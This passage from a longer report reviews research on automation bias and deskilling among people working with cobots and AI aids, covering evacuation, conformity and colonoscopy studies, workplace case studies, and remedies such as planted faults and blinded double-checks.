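Recording a worker's first decision is easy when software gives advice, but harder when a cobot acts. The keyboard worker can't form an independent opinion about which key comes next, because the cobot has already put it there. Asking the worker to name the right key first would show whether the cobot changed their mind, but it would also make them check the cobot's choice. The only clean comparison for this kind of work is probably with a separate group who receive no help from a robot.

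Access to the right answer also helps people judge advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated language models' answers about complex heart operations, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way, so they had been too generous at first. A worker with a clear picture of the finished product beside the bench has a similar reference, if they look at it.

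### Following a robot through smoke

The Georgia Institute of Technology's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the best-known experiment on obeying a physical robot. Paul Robinette and his colleagues had assumed that people would stop following a robot that had already made mistakes. In the experiment, a hidden researcher controlled a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went to the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm.

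When volunteers left the room during the emergency, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the way they had come in. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. Another 16 people took part in exploratory trials with other kinds of failure. For several of them, the robot had broken down on the way to the room, and an experimenter had told them so. Volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

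Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable. The exit was a real way out, and in a fire the familiar entrance may be the dangerous one. The signs pointed elsewhere, but they couldn't show where the fire was. Only the dark room is a convincing case of people following an instruction they could see was bad, and few volunteers faced it.

The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure when people were under time pressure. They also considered more ordinary explanations, listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, since an experimenter had asked them to follow it a few minutes earlier. This last explanation would weaken the result as evidence about how people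 behave in fires, but less so as evidence about factories, where managers also tell people to work with the robot.

Other evacuation experiments do not show such obedience. According to Georgia Tech, participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) knew of only one test outside his own group's research that used a physical robot with human evacuees. That robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees to follow its guidance. Wagner, who worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in real emergencies.

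The presence of other people may explain part of the difference. Each Georgia Tech volunteer met the robot alone. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions earlier simulations by Wagner's group in which people often followed the crowd and ignored the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulation were more likely to follow the robot instead of the crowd when the robot explained its directions.

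None of these robots was a cobot, and an evacuation lasts minutes and happens once. The nearest factory equivalent is perhaps a worker alone on a night shift with no time to think. Most bench work is calmer, and workers have the evidence in front of them.

### Agreeing with a group of robots

Researchers who study conformity test whether people will give up their own answer to match everybody else's. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The task was easy, but participants went along with the actors about a third of the time.

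*Humans Conform to Robots*, by Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), reports that the first attempts to repeat this with robots in place of actors failed. In a study by Vollmer, Read and colleagues, *Children conform, adults resist*, three humanoid Nao robots, about 60 centimetres tall, gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines (Universität Bielefeld). Children between seven and nine often agreed with the robots, but adults did not.

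Salomons and colleagues suspected that adults resist a robot's wrong answer because they can see the right one and have no reason to believe the robot. They therefore used a game with no objectively correct answers. Thirty people played it with three robots, and every player chose a preliminary answer and then a final one. Participants who saw the robots' preliminary answers changed their own to match 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not. Many stopped switching to the robots' answers once the robots had chosen badly.

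*A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a follow-up with 63 people, separated two reasons for changing an answer. People may think the group knows better, or they may feel uncomfortable standing alone. Robots produced both effects. The first is close to epistemic deference. The second is social pressure, which there is less reason to expect from a single bench-mounted arm, although a voice might add some. Schreuter found that people changed their quiz answers more often for a virtual assistant with a human voice than for one that communicated in text.

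If these results carry over to factories, people will resist a cobot when its mistake is as obvious as a difference in line length, such as a wrong key they have compared with the manual. They will give way when they are unsure, as an inspector might be about a possible crack. We can learn little from these results about workers who never make the comparison, because everybody in the experiments had to form an opinion. Failing to compare was probably the more common problem at the keyboard bench.

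### Bainbridge's argument about practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes it unlikely that workers can always recover their own judgement when they need it. If she is right, deference matters more. Her paper was about industrial process control, such as running a chemical plant, and did not report an experiment.

The loss of skill begins with how designers divide the work. They automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means monitoring the process and taking over when the automation can't cope. Taking over requires practical skill and a good understanding of the process, and people keep both by using them. An operator who only monitors gets little practice, so they are likely to be less skilled than an ordinary operator when they have to step in. Stepping in also takes more skill than ordinary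 operation, because something unusual has gone wrong.

Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than manual operators. Operators of the most reliable systems need the most training, because they have the fewest chances to practise. She also pointed out that early automation depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience.

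Jovchevski and colleagues describe a problem distinct from skill loss, in which automation suppresses people's opportunities to develop expertise in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* gives the example of a trainee who completes an operation with step-by-step prompts but never learns how the steps fit together or what to do when one fails. The trainee's results look fine until the prompts are removed, so the review proposes testing whether trainees still perform well without them.

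How much skill a cobot worker may lose depends on which tasks the robot takes over. At the keyboard bench, the worker still fits keys all day and stays good at it. But the robot chooses the keys and can also inspect the result, and a supervisor needs those same skills to notice its mistakes. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies quite well to that bench, even though the worker is busy, but much less to a cobot that only holds a heavy part while somebody decides where to drill.

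Airline pilots provide some evidence that judgement suffers more than manual skill when people rely on automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues had not measured the pilots' skills before they began using automation, so some of these weaknesses may predate it.

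### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best before-and-after measurement of skill loss comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared how well 19 very experienced doctors worked without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

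Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a commentary published with the study, the endoscopist Omer Ahmad called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

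Others were less convinced because the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so tiredness may explain why doctors found less.

The third row of the table supports this doubt. In randomised trials, AI of this kind usually raises the detection rate, yet the Polish doctors found somewhat fewer adenomas with the AI than they had before it was introduced. The difference could easily be chance, but it could also arise if the doctors were busier or the patients had fewer adenomas. Skill loss could produce it too, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into the camera's view, so a doctor who has become less thorough will find fewer adenomas even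 with the AI.

Even if the AI caused the fall, Bainbridge's explanation does not fit very well, because the doctors kept practising. By these counts they performed 648 unaided examinations in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first, and each doctor had performed more than 2,000 examinations in their career. It seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark and searched less actively when none appeared. Budzyń and colleagues themselves wrote of an effect on the doctors' behaviour. Such a habit might disappear quickly if the AI were removed, whereas a lost skill would take practice to restore, but the study did not follow the doctors for long enough to show which had happened.

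The closest factory parallel is a robot that marks defects for a human inspector. If the Polish result is right and applies to factories, an inspector who had worked with the robot would later find fewer defects when inspecting alone. The circuit-board experiment could not detect this, because no participant inspected boards alone after working with the robot. A cobot that hands over parts is a looser parallel, since the worker is not searching an image and has no marks to wait for.

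### No measurement of cobot operators

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of cobot operators that measures their unaided performance before and after months of working with the robot. The keyboard experiment measured how students worked by hand before their session with the cobot but not afterwards, and the session was too short for them to lose much skill.

Workers' own reports of losing skill cannot fill this gap, because people who no longer practise a task have few chances to find out how well they still do it. A factory could measure any loss of skill by removing the cobot for a shift every few months and planting the same kinds of wrong parts each time. It would need a similar group of workers without a cobot to avoid the problem in the Polish study. Workers hired after the cobot arrived have no earlier performance to compare with, so the factory would also have to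 test them against people who learned the job by hand.

Losing some skills would hardly matter. If a cobot breaks down twice a year and the line can wait for a technician, it makes little difference that nobody can lay out 40 keys as quickly as before. Losing the ability to recognise a wrong key would matter more, because the worker needs it to supervise the robot every day it is working.

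## What workers, experts and workplace studies report

Most evidence from real workplaces is what people say about their work. Interviews and questionnaires can show whether a worker is bored, feels in control or trusts the robot. They are much less useful for counting the wrong parts a worker let through, because workers can't report errors they didn't notice. Laboratory studies that use questionnaires to measure reactions to a cobot's faults have the same limitation.

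### Trust ratings after a fault

*Analyzing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people did assembly tasks with a cobot, either taking turns with it or working at the same time. The researchers deliberately introduced robot failures, communication errors and motion errors. They collected ratings, completion times and heart-rate variability, the small changes in the interval between heartbeats that can indicate stress.

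The faults reduced trust and made the cobot seem less safe. Motion errors caused the stronger stress reactions, while robot failures mainly made the cobot seem less reliable. Clear feedback through both sound and images helped trust recover. The researchers call these results preliminary, but the pattern is plausible, because an arm that moves unexpectedly is alarming regardless of its effect on the product. A cobot that smoothly hands over the wrong part would probably cause neither stress nor doubts about its reliability until somebody noticed the error.

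Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people with no experience of robots solve six tangram puzzles, in which seven flat pieces fill an outline. A one-armed robot called TIAGo placed four pieces and the participant placed three. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each failure once. After each failure, the robot ignored it, mentioned that something might have gone wrong, or explained the failure and, if needed, corrected it.

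After the first puzzle, in which the robot placed all four pieces correctly, participants rated their trust at 6.66 out of 7 on average, although the researchers had warned them that it might make minor errors. After the first failure the average fell to 5.69. Trust did not differ significantly by whether the later failures were of the same kind or different kinds (p = 0.36). Participants did rate the robot as less intelligent when the failures differed, but only after the second failure, not the third. The abstract implies a stronger result, that repeating the same failure lowered both ratings less. Acknowledging the failure led to higher trust after a misplaced piece or a failed grip, but made no significant difference after a freeze.

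Trust can fall in this way only if people notice the fault. Suppose people who notice an error rate the robot 5.7 and people who miss it still rate it 6.7. If half the group misses the error, the average is 6.2. A group in which everyone noticed it but nobody minded much could produce the same average. A small fall in trust may therefore mean that the fault was harmless or that it was hard to see, and a fault that is hard to see is much worse for a factory.

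The freezing failure is a partial example. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that users largely did not notice it, and that acknowledging it lowered the robot's ratings. Their statistics do not establish that the ratings fell, and they did not test whether people noticed the pause at the time. Some participants evidently noticed it but took it for "processing time", so they had no reason to blame the robot.

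One participant said of the misplaced triangle, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." This person saw evidence of an error and briefly doubted their own judgement instead of the robot's, which is close to the deference that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Although this is only one comment, from somebody new to robots, it is more revealing than the trust ratings, which covered how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed but not how sure participants were of themselves. The researchers did not count how many participants corrected the triangle.

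### Asking people how much they would check

A more direct approach is to ask people about monitoring. "Complacency potential" is a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Researchers had long measured it with a scale from the early 1990s that asked mostly about trust in particular technologies, some now obsolete, such as video recorders. For *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues wrote ten new statements and had 475 people rate them online.

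The answers formed two weakly correlated scales (*r* = 0.14), one of five statements about using automation to relieve a heavy workload and one of five about monitoring it. Most respondents agreed that they should pay attention to how an automated aid performs, but they also leaned towards agreeing that "carefully watching automation takes time away from more important or interesting things". Someone assembling parts beside a cobot could easily hold both opinions and may act on the second when busy.

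To test the scales, Merritt and colleagues asked the same people to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. People with higher scores on the monitoring scale, who saw less point in monitoring, said they would monitor less (*r* = −0.38). Scores on the workload scale and the old scale were not significantly related to the answers. A general tendency to trust machines was only weakly related to them (*r* = −0.15), which is another reason not to treat trust as a measure of how often people check automation.

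(The abstract gives the correlation as −0.42, but this is the coefficient from a regression. The article also contradicts itself about which way the scale runs. The direction given here follows from the wording of the statements.)

A correlation of −0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of those in the less willing half on the scale would also be in the lower half for intended monitoring, compared with 50% by chance. The scale would therefore be a poor basis for choosing who should supervise a cobot.

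Even this probably overstates how well the scale predicts behaviour. Respondents gave both sets of answers in one sitting, and someone who has just called monitoring a waste of time may want to sound consistent. Nobody had to monitor a real machine, and most respondents knew automation from everyday products such as car navigation. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale with eye tracking or with the time people take to notice a failure. Timing would be the better test, because some students in the life-support experiments looked at the right readings without taking them in.

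### What workers do beside the robot

EU-OSHA commissioned interviews at workplaces that already use robots or AI. *Advanced robotic automation* (Heinold, Rosen and Wischniewski, 2023) compares 11 case studies, three of them about cobots. The nine organisations studied include car-parts suppliers, a sawmill equipment supplier, a hospital and a gas pipeline operator. The interviewers aimed to speak to managers, engineers, safety and data protection staff, and workers or their representatives for 60 to 90 minutes each.

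| Workplace | What the cobot does | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Automotive and industrial supplier, Slovenia | Lifts parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kg between workstations, 600 to 700 times a day | Inspects the parts |
| Maker of industrial switches and circuit breakers, Germany | Holds the workpiece during slow assembly | Does the complex assembly on the same piece |
| Automotive supplier, Portugal | Sews bags needed in car manufacturing | Loads and unloads the cobot, then uses the sewn pieces in final assembly |

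Only the Portuguese worker receives something the cobot has made and could pass on a defect in it, such as a bad seam. The German worker would probably notice at once if the cobot dropped or tilted the workpiece. In Slovenia the cobot makes no judgement about the parts, so the inspector has no verdict to rely on. Automation bias is therefore less likely to arise in these jobs than at the keyboard bench, and a lack of complaints about it from such workplaces is weak evidence that it is rare elsewhere.

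In the Slovenian case, the factory expanded its quality checks after the cobot took over the lifting. More generally, Heinold and colleagues report that assistive systems did not force people to do their main task faster. People spent the time they saved on smaller jobs or on the main task, for example by inspecting more thoroughly. An inspector may well do better work when a robot takes over the lifting, but can do worse when the robot inspects first, as in the circuit-board experiment.

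Supervision is a larger part of the job in the Swedish sawmill case, which involves AI and industrial robots but no cobot. The system examines boards and removes the bad ones, which people used to pull out by hand. Workers now oversee the line and monitor the system's decisions. Heinold and colleagues class this as a new kind of job, but do not report how many of the system's mistakes the workers catch.

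At the German manufacturer, another AI system reviews warnings from an X-ray inspection and classifies some as probable false alarms. Nobody inspects those parts again, so if the system dismisses a warning about a real defect, the operator has no chance to find it. The company has decided to rely on the system for this step, so a missed defect would not result from automation bias on the operator's part.

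### Too much trust and too little

Heinold and colleagues warn that excessive trust can lead to complacency, but the warning comes from earlier research, and they give no example from the companies they studied. They heard more about distrust. Workers trusted the new system from the start where their company already had a lot of automation. Where the system was among the first of its kind, some workers feared for their jobs or their safety, but these fears usually faded once they had worked with it.

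When the interviewees talked about trust, they mostly meant that the system did its task reliably and safely. A robot can be safe without being reliable. A worker who has spent a month beside a cobot without being hit has good reason to stop fearing the arm, but this experience doesn't show whether it picks the right part. If growing comfort with the arm also makes the worker less careful about checking its output, the worker is wrongly treating the robot's safety record as evidence of its accuracy.

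Working close to cobots may encourage this. In *Advanced robotics and automation*, an earlier review for EU-OSHA that also drew on expert interviews, Rosen, Heinold and colleagues (2022) cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and co-workers in which people trusted robots more when the robots were closer to them. Rosen and colleagues note that most research on complacency and automation bias concerns cognitive tasks, often in aviation or the military, but argue that designers should consider the same effects when robots do physical work.

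At one factory with more than 100 robots, workers have named about half of them and sometimes treat them as colleagues. The company takes this as a sign of acceptance. Heinold and colleagues add that workers are less likely to misuse or neglect systems they accept to this degree. That seems right for maintenance but less obvious for checking the robots' work, since people may be slower to suspect a machine they are fond of. The interviews do not show whether this happens.

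Dislike of the robot can also lead to poor supervision. In a few reports, workers who were averse to the technology did not carry out their maintenance or supervisory duties when the company failed to address their concerns. Such a worker might let a wrong part through because they resent the robot and have stopped caring what it does. This would look like complacency, but training the worker to trust the robot less would be the wrong response.

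### More interesting work

Companies reported many improvements, and Heinold and colleagues conclude that the benefits for health and safety outweighed the risks. Every company that set out to make work physically easier said it had succeeded. Most systems took over repetitive tasks and left people with more varied work or more time for the rest of their job. Some workers used the time to help colleagues. At the Portuguese plant, people used to spend an eight-hour shift at one station. After the cobot arrived, the company had them change stations every two hours, which balanced physical and mental demands and gave them more contact with each other.

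Some workers preferred a predictable routine to a supervisory job with more decisions, and some struggled to learn new skills quickly while adjusting to a new way of working. Heinold and colleagues also found that jobs could become more fragmented, with workers switching between tasks more often and having fewer chances to complete a piece of work from start to finish.

These reports mostly describe an escape from boring work and contain little about boredom from watching a robot. Escaping boring work is good for workers, but it does not necessarily mean that they check the robot better. In the attention model, people neglect a reliable machine when they have something else to do, and an interesting task may draw more attention away from it than a dull one. The Slovenian job avoids this conflict because the checking is the more interesting work.

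### Who sets the pace

None of the workers in Heinold and colleagues' case studies reported losing control, but most had to use the systems, and the companies adjusted production lines to match the machines' pace. In factories, feeling in control mainly meant being able to start and stop the robot. Workers may have had little control to lose, because standardised production had already left them little say in how they worked.

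The experts Rosen and colleagues interviewed, who came from public bodies, industry associations, universities and companies, were more worried. They feared that workers with little influence over a task would feel less competent and come to see themselves as merely supporting the robot. They wanted people to stay in control so that they could act when something unforeseen happened. This matters for automation bias because a worker who thinks of the job as serving the robot has less reason to question it. The review also describes how a flexible robot could instead give workers more control if its designers allow for it.

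A large survey supports some of these worries. In *Human–robot interaction*, a report for the EU agency Eurofound, Riso and Adascalitei (2024) analysed answers from about 27,000 workers in the EU. Around 3% of the workers, or roughly 800 people, used robots that interacted with them. Using such robots was associated with more intense work, more surveillance, a worse social environment and less autonomy.

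Riso and Adascalitei also drew on case studies of seven workplaces: warehouses in France and Italy, a factory in Lithuania, a cleaning company in Spain, a hospital in Italy, and a hospital laboratory and a restaurant in Sweden. Researchers spoke to 61 people, 31 of them workers in focus groups. The technologies included cleaning cobots in Spain and cobots that handled test samples in the Swedish laboratory. From these cases, Riso and Adascalitei concluded that bad outcomes came from how work was organised and from management's choices, not from the robots themselves.

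The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence from the case studies. The workplaces that agreed to take part were eager to share good experiences, managers may have chosen which workers the researchers met, and the interviewees approved the case reports before publication. The survey avoids most of these problems, but it cannot show that robots caused the pressure, since employers may introduce robots where work is already fast and closely monitored.

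The two findings are compatible. If managers often use robots to raise the pace, robots will be associated with more intense work on average, even though a different manager could have used the same robot to slow the work down. A worker who has two seconds between parts, rather than ten, may have to trust what the cobot delivers without checking it. Neither source measured whether workers under more pressure missed more errors.

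### Skill and responsibility

In almost all of Heinold and colleagues' case studies, the companies tried to teach workers new skills, usually how to use the system and deal with basic errors. A few people moved into new jobs maintaining robots or helping to introduce them. But the company with the sewing cobot stopped teaching people to use the industrial sewing machine that the cobot had replaced, because it did not expect to need the skill.

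That may be a sensible decision about sewing, but workers there still need to recognise a bad seam. People who sewed for years probably learned this from their own mistakes, and new workers will have to learn it another way. Other organisations deliberately preserved the old skills. Operators of a self-driving excavator still had to know how to dig using manual controls, because the system could not handle every site, and doctors using AI in colonoscopies had to be able to find what the AI missed.

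These accounts describe what companies chose to teach. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, none of them measured unaided performance before and after. According to Riso and Adascalitei, the existing evidence on whether the design of technology causes deskilling is ambiguous and contradictory. Most of the workplaces they studied required no specific qualifications to work with the robots, although some jobs needed new digital, analytical or social skills.

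Workers can also be held responsible for faults they did little to cause. Heinold and colleagues point out that when a worker assembles a product alone, they control the pace of the work and the quality of the product. After moving into a supervisory role, they have less control but are still responsible for the result.

Rosen and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a robot more for errors when it acted more autonomously, but did not give it correspondingly more credit for success. They also cite evidence that working with a robot can weaken people's sense that they caused a result. A manager may therefore believe that the worker is guarding against the robot's mistakes while the worker considers them the robot's responsibility. Asking workers whether they feel responsible would reveal this disagreement but, as with the circuit-board inspectors, their answers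 would not show how well they check.

### What accident and quality records would miss

Heinold and colleagues describe no accident or faulty product that a company attributed to over-reliance on a cobot. This is weak evidence of how often such cases occur, because their study relied on interviews and did not audit records. Companies that discussed incident reporting said they required reports of accidents, and usually of near misses, and dealt with each one separately. Heinold and colleagues are inconsistent about whether reporting changed when the robots arrived. They write in one passage that the process stayed the same, but in another they mention companies that introduced a special system for accidents and near misses involving the new technology.

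Even a complete accident file would contain few errors like the wrong keys, because accident files record events that harmed people or nearly did, and a wrong key in a keyboard doesn't hurt anyone. Near-miss reports also depend on somebody noticing that something almost went wrong.

Quality records are a more likely place to find automation bias, but they usually start from the defect. An engineer who traces a wrong part to a faulty cobot program will correct the program and may close the case there. If the engineer also asks why the worker let the part through, "operator error" is an easy answer that covers rushing, poor training, resentment of the robot and excessive trust in it. A customer may find the defect weeks later, when nobody remembers whether the worker looked at the part. To attribute the mistake to automation bias, the factory would also have to show that the worker, or a similar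 one, would have caught the error if a cobot had not delivered the part.

Aviation investigates errors more thoroughly than factories do. Crash investigators can often reconstruct what the instruments showed and what the crew did, but no factory would make that effort for a wrong key. According to Merritt and colleagues, investigators of several major incidents named complacency as a contributing factor. However, Dekker and Hollnagel warned that "complacency" can label a missed failure without explaining it.

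Quality records can also improve while people check less. Suppose a cobot delivers 40,000 keys a month and one in 1,000 is wrong. If workers catch 90% of the 40 wrong keys, four reach customers. The factory then improves the cobot so that only one key in 10,000 is wrong. The workers now rarely see a mistake and catch only half of the four wrong keys, so two reach customers. In this invented example, complaints could halve while the share of errors that workers catch falls from 90% to 50%. The decline would show only if the cobot started making more mistakes again, or if the factory also counted the wrong keys that workers caught, which they may replace without telling anyone.

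## Ways to keep people checking

Researchers have tested several ways of getting people to check machines more carefully, nearly always using machines that give advice on a screen. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments concerned healthcare and none used a cobot, so applying the results to factory work takes some guesswork. Romeo and Conti describe the results without pooling them, and acknowledge that their database search missed several relevant studies.

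### Planting known faults

Airport security routinely uses a method called threat image projection to deal with rare targets. From time to time, software inserts a false image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. Screeners therefore find something fairly often, and the airport learns how much each of them misses.

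A factory could plant errors for people to find, such as a wrong key in a cobot's delivery or a defective board with the robot's mark removed. This should help if people miss defects because they are rare. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, raising the share of images that contained a target from 1% to 10% roughly halved the share of targets that people missed. If inspectors behaved similarly and the robot left ten defects in every 1,000 boards, the factory would have to plant about 90 more to get the same improvement, which is more extra handling than most factories would accept.

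A smaller number of planted faults might still be useful. People in the 1990s gauge experiment caught far more of the computer's failures when its reliability varied, and planted faults could make a cobot's reliability seem to vary without making the cobot worse. They would also show what share of wrong parts workers catch, which customer complaints do not reveal. A few dozen a month would be enough for a rough estimate.

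The false bomb disappears when the screener presses a button, but if a worker misses a wrong key, somebody has to retrieve it before the keyboard leaves the factory. Each planted part therefore needs a hidden tag or a recorded serial number. The faults also have to resemble the robot's own mistakes, or workers will learn to spot only the planted ones. The circuit-board and keyboard experiments also planted faults, but to measure people's checking rather than improve it, so they give no evidence of how well this remedy works beside a robot.

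### Letting people see the machine fail

In the life-support experiments, which used a screen-based aid, students who had discovered one wrong diagnosis rarely accepted another. A trainer could recreate this experience by programming a cobot to deliver a wrong part and letting the trainee find it.

Merely telling people that a machine can fail seems less reliable. Participants in the gauge experiment had this warning, and many still missed the computer's failures. Romeo and Conti report mixed results from more recent work. In an experiment by Kupfer and co-workers, 93 people chose job candidates with an AI's help, and those who had learned about its possible errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Rezazade Mehrizi and co-workers gave 92 radiologists favourable or unfavourable information about an AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference.

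Training with failures can also make people trust a machine too little. Nourani and co-workers varied whether people first saw an AI's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but came to underestimate the system, so the researchers recommend showing trainees both correct and wrong outputs. More distrust would have made the results worse at the Siemens factory, where workers overruled an AI's correct judgements. Cobot training should probably mix the two kinds of output and state how often each kind of error occurs, since a training session will contain far more errors than a normal week.

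General education about AI is a less certain remedy. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 people identify aircraft with an AI's advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to avoid the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to the right balance. A short course might therefore take someone from too little reliance to too much, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train any of them.

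Failure training takes a few hours at the bench and may spoil some parts. It is unclear how long its effect lasts. The life-support students kept checking for the rest of one session, but a cobot worker may see thousands of correct parts before the next wrong one.

### Handing the work back

Another option is to return the robot's task to the worker at set intervals. In a 1996 experiment with a gauge task like the earlier one, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants manual control for ten minutes in the middle of the session. After the computer took over again, the participants caught more of its failures.

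Handing work back to the worker loses whatever the robot would have saved in that time. At the keyboard bench this loss was small, because most students were no faster with the cobot than by hand. Having the worker pick the keys for one keyboard in ten would barely slow production and would force the worker to use the manual. It would also provide some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators of automated systems lacked. Where a cobot lifts heavy parts, having the worker lift them instead would strain the worker's back and give them hardly any practice in judging the product.

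The company would probably have to choose which tasks to hand back, because workers may pick the ones that save time, as the keyboard students did, rather than the ones that keep them alert.

Giving operators more control in general has only weak support from the keyboard experiment, and it requires training and time at the bench.

### Holding people accountable

If people check less because nobody can tell who did the checking, making each person accountable should help. In a screen-based experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants showed less automation bias. In Cymek's experiment with pairs of people monitoring the same automation, individual feedback removed most of the drop in effort.

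Romeo and Conti nevertheless write that accountability "lacks empirical support". They rely on an earlier review that reached a similar view and on the experiment by Kupfer and co-workers, in which stressing people's responsibility did not significantly change how much they checked. The 2000 experiment falls outside the period they searched. The findings may disagree because reminding people that they are responsible is different from telling them that somebody will look at their results. The inspectors in the circuit-board experiment already felt responsible, so a reminder would presumably have changed little.

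Having inspectors sign for every circuit board is mostly a reminder to check if nobody finds out whether their inspections were right. If the factory deliberately put faults in some boards, it would know which of those faults each inspector had missed and could hold inspectors accountable for what they signed.

Workers who are penalised for missed defects but not for false alarms have a reason to reject good parts. The Eurofound survey found that surveillance of workers already tends to be greater where robots are used, and scoring workers individually would add to it. It would also be unfair to score them on errors that the pace of the line gave them no time to find.

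### Deciding before seeing the robot's answer

The remedies so far try to make people more willing to check. Hiding the machine's answer until they have decided forces them to make their own judgement first. Buçinca and co-workers tested this and two similar arrangements in 2021 with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, some had to ask for the suggestion, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these arrangements reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less and found them more demanding. The arrangements also helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, who may have needed the least help.

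Agudo and co-workers found something similar in two experiments, with 80 and 160 people, in which participants judged whether a defendant was guilty. People who saw an AI's wrong assessment first were more likely to agree with it than people who had already made up their minds. Agudo and co-workers conclude that a person should make the main decision and the AI should provide a second opinion. The cobot YuMi had a similar role in the Duplo experiments, where it checked the bricks people had placed.

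Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has drawbacks too. Cabitza and co-workers compared the two orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall, though its wrong answers did more harm. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to a wrong judgement when the AI disagreed. When it agreed, they could trust it too much later. In an experiment by Cao and co-workers, people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look before seeing the AI's suggestion, and more on the AI when they had less time afterwards.

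In a factory, the cobot's answer is easy to hide when it appears as marks on a screen. When the cobot delivers parts, a cover would have to hide each key it picked until the worker had looked up which one was needed. This would probably catch most wrong keys, but the worker would be repeating the cobot's selection, so the cobot would save them only the fetching.

### What a blinded double-check costs

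In a blinded double-check, the inspector does not see the robot's findings. In Cymek's experiments, people who checked a colleague's work this way did not loaf. Nobody in the circuit-board experiment did a blinded double-check of a robot's work, so the following example assumes that inspectors who did one would do as well as the people who worked alone.

All the inputs are illustrative. A line produces 10,000 circuit boards, and 2% of them have one defect each. The robot finds 95% of these 200 defects and misses ten. An inspector then looks at every board, at a cost of €30 an hour. The detection rates of 66% and 85% come from the circuit-board experiment. Search times did not differ in that experiment, so the extra two seconds per board in the blinded check are for marking defects the robot has already found and comparing the two sets of marks.

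| | Robot's marks visible | Blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's time per board | 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Inspector's total time | 27.8 hours | 33.3 hours |
| Share of the robot's misses found | 66% | 85% |
| Defects found after the robot | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Defects that reach customers | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Blinding takes 5.6 more hours and catches 1.9 more defects, so each additional defect costs about 2.9 hours, or €88. In general, the cost of each additional defect caught is

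*t* × *w* / (*q* × *m* × *g*)

where *t* is the extra time per board, *w* the cost of that time, *q* the share of boards with a defect, *m* the share of defects the robot misses, and *g* the increase in the share of those that the inspector finds.

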